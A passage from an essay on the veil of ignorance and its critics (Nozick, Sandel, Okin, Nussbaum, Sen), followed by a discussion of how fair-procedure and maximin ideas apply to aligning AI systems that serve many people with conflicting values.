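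People who actually consent to such a rule cannot raise Dworkin's objection. But people are often least uncertain about their own position when impartiality matters most. The men who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 could not foresee most of the disputes it would govern, yet the slaveholders among them knew they would never be slaves. Later generations also live under constitutions they had no part in choosing.

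Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, explains the veil as a product of evolution. His *Natural Justice* (2005) points to foraging bands that share food. Today's successful hunter may catch nothing tomorrow, so sharing works as insurance for people who don't know which of them will need it. Binmore thinks our sense of fairness grew out of such arrangements and helps us settle on one of the many stable ways of living together. Since no outside power enforces a society's most basic rules, they must be self-enforcing, meaning each person does best by keeping to them as long as the others do.

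This changes what people behind the veil can agree on. Suppose Ann and Bob can take 4 each, or toss a coin between an arrangement that gives Ann 9 and Bob 1 and another that gives Ann 1 and Bob 9. The toss gives each an average of 5, so Harsanyi's observer prefers it. But if Ann wins, Bob will demand another toss, and nobody can force him to accept the result of the first. If both foresee this, they will take 4 each. Binmore concludes that Harsanyi would be right if an outside authority enforced the agreement, and that without one the result is closer to Rawls's.

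Binmore's account explains why people find the veil attractive without relying on an imaginary contract. It gives little help to someone who wonders whether her society's idea of fairness is good, because a stable arrangement may also be cruel. Binmore accepts this limit because he doesn't believe in a moral standard beyond the norms people have evolved.

### Whether the design decides the result

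Rawls openly adjusted the original position until it produced principles that fitted our firmest judgments, such as that slavery is wrong. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) also remarked that the initial situation has indefinitely many variations, each of which may lead to different principles. A critic therefore has to show that the design excludes something it should include, not merely that it affects the result.

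In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that the original position leaves out history. His entitlement theory holds that people have a just claim to what they acquired fairly or received from someone who had a just claim to it. An end-state principle instead judges a distribution by how much each person ends up with. Nozick argued that parties who know nothing about their past can choose only end-state principles, because they will treat everything as if it had fallen from heaven.

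He illustrates this with students who have taken an exam but have not seen their grades. They must agree on a principle for dividing the total marks. One option is to give each student the grade they earned. Another is to reverse the list, so that the student who earned the lowest grade gets the highest, and so on. Students who care only about their own grades, and have no idea how they did, have no reason to prefer the first principle to the second, though most of us think there is an excellent reason to prefer it.

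Nozick's best-known example is about what happens after a society adopts an end-state principle. It begins with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people gladly pay, and he ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on him, so Nozick asks what could be unjust about the result. But the result no longer matches the original distribution. A government that wanted to preserve that distribution would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they like, or keep taking it back afterwards.

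Rawls replied that the difference principle applies to public rules, such as tax laws, not to individual deals. Chamberlain and his fans know the tax rates before the season starts, and nobody needs to monitor what they do. Rawls compared such rules to the draft in professional basketball, which lets the weakest teams choose new players first. The draft keeps the league competitive without changing the result of any game. A society needs similar rules because many separate deals, each fair, can concentrate wealth over generations until some children have far better chances than others and some citizens far more political power. If the rules are just and everyone follows them, people are entitled to whatever they end up with.

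The reply largely answers the complaint about constant interference, but it doesn't answer the exam example. Rawls thinks people's entitlements come from just rules, while Nozick thinks just rules must respect entitlements that people already have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls hides people's holdings because everyone in John Locke's social contract knows what they own, and those without property could rationally give up their political rights to those who have it. This is a strong reason to keep bargaining power out of the agreement, but it doesn't show that what people have done or made should also be kept out. Nozick admitted in a footnote that it is hard to tell which side is assuming what it needs to prove.

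Nozick noted that his argument holds whatever decision rule the chooser uses, so it also applies to Harsanyi. Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's history but ranks societies only by utility. If two societies have the same utilities, but the rich earned their wealth in one and stole it in the other, the observer is indifferent between them.

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel argued that Rawls's parties are no one in particular, because Rawls has removed the loyalties and convictions that make someone a definite person. People don't choose all of these as they might choose a career. A devout woman, for example, may be unable to think of her faith as one aim among others that she could revise. Sandel also argued that the difference principle treats talents as if they belonged to everyone, and that this makes sense only among people who already share a strong sense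 of community.

Rawls answered that the parties are artificial figures in a thought experiment and that he was not describing what people are like. A party that doesn't know which faith a citizen holds will still protect freedom of religion, which answers the claim that such a party could not choose at all. But Rawls also assumed that citizens have a fundamental interest in being able to revise their aims, and the devout woman may not agree that she has one. Harsanyi's observer is even less of a particular person, since he takes on everybody's tastes in turn and has none of his own to use in comparing their lives.

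In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls tried to accommodate people like her. He had earlier presented the original position as expressing our nature as free and rational beings, an idea he took from Kant. He came to think that citizens of a free society will always disagree about such matters, and that a theory of justice for all of them cannot depend on one side's philosophy. He now used the original position to represent an idea he found in democratic political culture, that citizens are free and equal. A Catholic, a Kantian and an atheist could each accept this idea for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. He would let a strict religious community raise its children in its faith, provided they learned that leaving it is not a crime.

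The change makes the theory easier for believers to accept, but it also narrows the theory's claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls no longer said that his principles hold for every society, only that they are objective for reasonable people who see themselves as free and equal citizens. He also came to regard his theory as one of several reasonable liberal views. Amartya Sen thought Rawls should have conceded more. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another is too poor to have any other toys, and the third made it. An impartial person could support each child's claim, and Sen saw no reason to expect people behind a veil to all choose the same principle.

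### Who has a place in the agreement

Rawls's first edition suggested thinking of the parties as heads of families. Susan Okin, a feminist political philosopher, objected that such parties would be men and that nobody would represent their wives. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she added that Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure but said almost nothing about whether it was just. Yet children first learn about justice in the family, and women do most of the unpaid work there.

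Rawls replied that the parties don't know their sex and that wives have the same rights and opportunities as any other citizen, which no family may take away. He also proposed that the law entitle a wife who raises the children to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. But he let couples decide how to divide the work, so the unequal division that Okin criticised could continue as long as it was voluntary. Okin wanted to keep the veil. She thought people who really didn't know whether they would be men or women would demand much greater changes to the family than Rawls did, and Rawls later wrote that he would like to think she was right.

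Charles Mills made a related criticism about race. Rawls's parties choose principles for a society in which everyone complies with them. Mills argued that such principles cannot show how a country with a history of racial oppression should make amends. Rawls's defenders answer that we need an account of a just society to measure how far ours falls short. But measuring an injustice doesn't settle who owes what to whom, which depends on history that Rawls's parties cannot see.

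Rawls left some people out because he saw society as cooperation for mutual advantage among people who are "roughly similar in physical and mental powers". In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he set aside people whose needs or mental capacities fall outside a normal range, hoping to deal with them once he had a theory for everyone else. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argued that this confuses the people who choose the principles with the people the principles are for. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to negotiate a contract, but institutions can still treat her unjustly. Nussbaum said the same of animals. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but did not count it as a matter of justice.

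Since the parties behind the veil are trustees, one of them could represent the disabled woman without knowing about her disability. She is excluded instead by the assumption that justice holds between people who can all contribute. Nussbaum therefore started from what each individual needs for a decent life, such as health, bodily safety and relationships with others, and argued that a just society must guarantee a minimum of each.

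Sen had already objected that primary goods are the wrong measure even for people with less severe disabilities. A man who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than his neighbour to get to work, so equal incomes leave him with less freedom. Rawls answered that his list was designed around the abilities citizens need, and that legislators, who know more than the parties do, could provide for medical needs. Harsanyi's approach includes more people, because his observer can imagine being anyone, whether or not they contribute. But Sen pointed out in the 1970s that maximising total utility may give a person with a disability less money than others if the disability reduces the satisfaction they get from each extra dollar.

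Rawls's contract is also limited to a single society. Sen argued that a group can be perfectly fair to its own members while ignoring the foreigners its decisions affect, and that its members may share prejudices that a veil won't remove. He borrowed an example from Adam Smith: even the philosophers of ancient Athens defended the killing of unwanted infants, because it was an established custom. Like Smith, Sen thought we should ask how our practices look to people from elsewhere.

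In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls used a second original position to deal with other countries. Its parties represent whole societies and do not know their society's population, wealth or resources. Rawls argued that they would agree on eight principles, including independence, human rights, limits on war, and a duty to help societies too poor or disrupted to support decent institutions, but he did not include a global difference principle. Thomas Pogge, Charles Beitz and others objected that the parties should be individuals, since children don't choose to be born in a poor country any more than they choose to be born into a poor family. Rawls thought that strong duties of distribution arise only among people who share a society's basic institutions. This view may justify some difference in what we owe to foreigners, but it is harder to defend when trade and international debt also shape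 how they live. Harsanyi's observer can avoid the problem by counting everyone in the world.

### Saving for people who do not yet exist

Future generations pose a different difficulty. Suppose each generation produces 100 units of goods, plus two more for every unit the previous generation saved. If nobody saves, every generation consumes 100. If every generation saves 20, the first consumes 80 and each later one consumes 120.

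Rawls's parties all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which. Their ancestors have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. If they saved 20, they would lose 20 and gain nothing. The difference principle gives them no reason to save either. If every generation saves, the first is the worst off, and later generations cannot send anything back to it, so the principle would forbid saving if it were applied across time.

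In 1971 Rawls solved this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. This gives them a reason to save, but it adds a concern for others that he had otherwise kept out of the original position. He later added the condition that the parties must choose a savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, he relied on this condition alone and credited Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and Jane English with the idea. Under this condition, the parties in the example compare a world in which everyone saves with one in which nobody does. They will consume 120 in the first and 100 in the second, unless they turn out to be the first generation.

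Rawls did not think this reasoning could fix an exact savings rate. The parties would ask a poor society to save little, because they might have to live in it, and a richer one to save more. Once a society could maintain just institutions, it would have no further duty to increase its wealth. He contrasted this with utilitarianism, which he thought could require extreme sacrifices from early generations.

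In the example, suppose there are eleven generations of equal size and each saves 90 instead of 20. The first now consumes only 10, but the other ten consume 190 each, and average consumption rises from about 116 to about 174. Harsanyi's observer prefers the higher rate if utility equals consumption or its logarithm. If utility is −1/y³, where y is consumption, the observer is much more cautious and chooses to save 20.

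## Choosing principles for AI that serves many people

One AI model may answer questions for millions of people who disagree about religion, politics and how to live. Its developers have to decide how it should act when users' values conflict. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), argued that discovering the true moral theory would not solve this problem, because evidence and argument alone could not persuade everyone to accept it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on the rest. Developers therefore need a fair way to choose principles that people can accept despite their moral disagreements.

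Gabriel described three ways to look for such principles. One relies on Rawls's overlapping consensus. Human rights are the obvious candidate, but there is a trade-off between wide agreement and useful guidance. Most people accept a right not to be attacked, but it gives an AI system little guidance about what to aim for. A right to health care gives more, but fewer people accept it.

Another way is to ask what people would choose for AI behind a veil that hides both their social position and their moral beliefs. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He was less sure that they would insist on human control and oppose large gaps between AI's winners and losers. Under a strong version of that last principle, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people. He also expected people to choose different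 principles for a personal assistant than for a system that helps run public services.

The remaining method, social choice, combines people's actual views, for example by voting. Voting can fail to give an answer. If one voter ranks three principles A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But if Dworkin is right that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, people need some other reason to accept principles chosen behind a veil. Gabriel thought that real endorsement could make principles binding, which gives voting an advantage over the veil. He suggested combining the methods, so citizens might vote on principles that someone had first worked out behind a veil.

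### From the veil to fair processes and bargains

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applied Rawls's own principles to AI. He argued that algorithms help form the basic structure of society because they now influence who gets parole, welfare payments and loans. If so, citizens are entitled to an explanation of how these systems work, and perhaps have a basic right to privacy. Fair equality of opportunity would also require the systems to help offset disadvantages that people were born with, not just ignore an applicant's race or sex.

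Westerstrand's *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) extended Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. She argued that developers should not enable mass surveillance even if it would benefit the least advantaged, because Rawls gives liberty priority. Like Gabriel's essay, her argument starts from Rawls's conclusions instead of repeating the thought experiment, so it depends on his being right about what the parties would choose. Rawls also designed his principles for institutions, so they give little guidance to an AI office assistant that has to decide whose meeting to move.

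In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argued that AI should be aligned with principles that result from fair processes. They rejected two common alternatives, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because both give too little guidance when several parties are involved and neither justifies a system's behaviour to the people it affects. The veil of ignorance is one candidate for a fair process, but their account does not depend on it.

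Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, moved further from Rawls. Their ideal is the bargain that rational, well-informed people would strike if each had to end up better off than without a deal. One way to calculate it, from the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply everyone's gains and choose the arrangement with the largest product. If one arrangement gives Ann a gain of 9 and Bob a gain of 1, and another gives each of them 4, the products are 9 and 16, so the equal arrangement is chosen although its total is lower. Multiplying also avoids a difficulty with Harsanyi's sum, since doubling all of Bob's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

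However, these bargainers know who they are and what they would have without a deal. Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units to divide, and if they fail to agree, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets nothing. The product of their gains is highest when Ann gets 7 and Bob gets 3. Rawls used the veil to keep this kind of bargaining power out of the agreement. Levine and colleagues mention a choice behind the veil only as one more method an AI system might use.

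No system can negotiate with everyone affected by each of its decisions, so Levine and colleagues proposed that AI should follow rules in routine cases and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They tested this on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file when it cannot contact the file's owner. Models that simulated a negotiation every time were almost always right, but they generated the most text. Models that relied on rules generated little text and did badly where breaking a rule would have benefited everyone. Models that first chose between the two methods came out in between on both accuracy and amount of text. The researchers derived the right answers from their own theory, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory, but not that the people affected would accept the results.

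### An experiment with an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people behind a veil of ignorance to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, with a bonus for every tree. Some fields had many more trees than others. In most of the studies the researchers told participants that the other three members were human, although they were computer programs.

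The assistant could follow one of two principles. Under the first, it would collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the dense fields, where its work yielded most. Under the second, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. A control group chose between the principles after learning which field they had, and the veil group chose before they knew.

| Study | What was different | Recruits | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that no longer paid |
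|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic task | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Live game with moving figures | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | No significant effect |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a choice in the two groups. If 25% of the control group and 75% of the veil group chose to help the worst off, the odds would be 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the ratio would be 9. The ratio of 9.3 in study 1 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies give better estimates of the effect, both a little over 2.

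The last column of the table covers the choices participants made once the veil was gone. After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The important cases were people whose principle had brought them the assistant's help the first time but would not do so again. In study 2, among people in this position who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of the veil group made the same choice again, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their choice.

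Weidinger and colleagues took this as support for Rawls's view that people will stand by what they choose behind the veil. But the comparison may exaggerate the veil's effect. Someone in the control group who knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst off out of self-interest, and would then have reason to switch when moved to a dense one. Nobody behind the veil could choose for that reason, so those behind it who chose to help the worst off probably included more people who already cared about fairness. More of them would therefore have kept their choice even if the veil had changed nobody's mind.

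Participants also explained their choices, and raters who did not know each person's group recorded whether the explanation mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and less than 3% for political views. This comparison favours fairness, because a person who has just chosen to help the worst off may say "it was fairer" simply to describe the choice, whereas the questions about risk were general. Study 4 also casts doubt on fairness as the explanation, because the veil still increased support for helping the worst off when the other players were bots, which could not benefit.

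The experiment's design also supports the fairness explanation. The computer assigned fields at random, so each participant had a one-in-four chance of each, as behind Harsanyi's veil. Anyone who wanted the highest expected bonus should have chosen the largest harvest, yet most people behind the veil did not. The harvest bonus was at most £1.50, and the value of money hardly changes over so small a range. Harsanyi therefore could not easily explain these choices, as he normally could, by saying that extra money loses value as people get richer.

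### From harvesting trees to governing AI

Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, wrote that people behind the veil consistently preferred to help the disadvantaged in all five versions of the game. That summary omits the result of study 5, in which participants saw charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles. Those behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the control group, but their choices did not differ significantly. With only 196 usable participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the words "most disadvantaged" may partly explain the effect in the other studies, which matters for developers because they also have to decide how to word principles for real systems.

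Participants had only two options, and neither was the floor constraint that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. A real assistant could guarantee everyone some help and then spend the rest of its time where it achieved the most. Weidinger and colleagues suggested testing such mixtures. They recruited only UK residents, which is a narrow basis for principles that would apply to users around the world.

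The most serious gap is that the experiment's veil hid only which field a person would get. Gabriel wanted a fair procedure because people disagree about values, and his veil hides their moral beliefs. Participants in the experiment kept their religion, politics and ideas of fairness, and everyone agreed that more trees were better. The results are therefore evidence about how people share an assistant's help when some are luckier than others. They are much weaker evidence about what an assistant should do when a devout user and an atheist disagree about how to teach a child.

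### When the people an AI serves expect different things

Disagreements about facts also cause problems, even if people have settled how much each person's interests should count. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what happens when an AI system's principals, the people whose interests it should serve, use different probabilities.

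In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own forecast, and Bob expects the same by his. Both prefer this policy to an equal split, although it amounts to a bet on the colour.

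A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that every such policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but with weights that change over time. After each observation, the system multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to that observation.

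Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob gave it 0.1, so his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If their forecasts had been 0.6 and 0.4, her weight would have risen only to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then have scored 18, less than the 20 for splitting it, so the robot would have split it. If they had agreed on the odds, the weights would not have changed, as in Harsanyi's case.

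The rule follows from how expected utility works. Before anyone sees the cake, Alice and Bob each weigh what the robot would do with a red cake by how likely they think red is. Bob thinks red is unlikely, so he gives up little by letting Alice have the cake if it is red, and in exchange he gets it if it is green, as he expects.

Bob may feel differently once he has no cake. He actually agreed to the policy, so Dworkin's complaint about hypothetical contracts does not apply. But he agreed because of a forecast he now knows was poor. Critch and Russell acknowledged that the arrangement works only if principals remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. They hoped that such policies would encourage rival nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. A nation that loses the bet may have the motive and the means to withdraw, and as Binmore pointed out,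 no outside authority can force it to keep its promise.

The losses can also build up. After five independent events occur that Alice thought 90% likely and Bob thought 10% likely, her weight is 59,049 times his. That ratio applies to everything the system does for them, not only to cakes. In a system that serves the public, the people who lose influence this way could be those with the least access to reliable information.

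Someone behind Harsanyi's veil would reject this bet, just as they would reject the one between the two football fans, because an equal chance of being Alice or Bob is worth 15 with the bet and 20 with an even split. The conflict between the principals' wishes and an impartial choice would disappear if the principals came to agree on the odds. Critch and Russell suggested that future systems should help principals share information before settling the weights.

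### Training for the worst-off group

Engineers can also build maximin directly into training. Let R_g(π) be the average reward that group g receives when a system follows policy π, and let p_g be the group's share of users. Averaging chooses the policy that maximises Σ p_g R_g(π). Maximin chooses

max over π of min over g of R_g(π),

which is the policy whose worst-served group does best. Suppose developers can choose between three policies.

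| Policy | Majority (80% of users) | Minority (20%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Z | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Averaging selects X and neglects the minority. Maximin selects Z, although each member of the majority gets 1.9 less than under Y and each member of the minority gets 0.1 more. A floor of 5 would rule out X and select Y.

A common way to train for maximin is to give each group a weight, improve the policy for the weighted sum, and then move weight towards whichever group is doing worst. With equal weights, the best policy in the example is Y. The system moves to Z only when the minority has more than 95% of the weight. These weights depend on how badly each group is served, unlike Critch and Russell's, which depend on how well people predict events.

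Emily Diana and colleagues used this method for prediction in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021). They aimed to minimise the highest group error rate rather than equalise error rates, because a developer can equalise them by making predictions worse for the groups that were doing well. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues applied maximin to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Standard training from human feedback fits a single reward model, which scores answers, to everyone's pooled comparisons between answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* instead fits several reward models to different groups and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. Compared with standard training, this raised minority groups' win rates by more than 33% without making the majority worse off.

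Such a gain leaves no group worse off when the groups' wishes are compatible, as when one group wants cheerful answers and another wants short ones. If the groups want opposite things, developers must choose between X, Y and Z. Standard training may not even maximise average utility. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer one answer, with a utility gain of 1, and 40% strongly prefer another, with a gain of 5. The second answer gives higher average utility, but if everyone reliably picks their favourite, the first wins most comparisons.

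Maximin faces a further problem because comparisons between answers show how much better one answer is than another for a group, but not how well off the group is. We could add 5 to the minority's reward under every policy without contradicting any of its comparisons. Averaging would still select X, but the lowest rewards would now be 7 for X, 8 for Y and 6.1 for Z, so maximin would switch from Z to Y. Developers therefore need a common starting point, such as each group's reward from an earlier model, and their choice can determine who counts as worst off. Rawls avoided this problem by comparing primary goods.

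The result also depends on how developers divide people into groups. Suppose English speakers receive a reward of 9 in cities and 3 in the country, Spanish speakers receive 5 in cities and 7 in the country, and all four sets of users are equally large. If developers group users by language, both groups average 6 and nobody seems worse off. If they group users by place, city users average 7 and country users 5. Only dividing users by both language and place reveals the group at 3. If developers keep dividing until each person is a separate group, the system may end up serving whoever is hardest to please.

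Methods such as *MaxMin-RLHF* that infer groups from people's feedback sort people by their tastes in answers, so the worst-off group need not be disadvantaged in any other way. It could consist of wealthy professionals with unusual demands. LaCroix (2026) argued in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that whose interests count is a question of governance. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. Those communities may not be users at all, so a maximin objective defined over users would leave them out. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends focusing less on involving people in training and more on holding AI accountable to those it affects. The AI's decisions would then be subject to democratic oversight, and people could demand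 reasons for them and challenge them, as they can with a public official's decisions.
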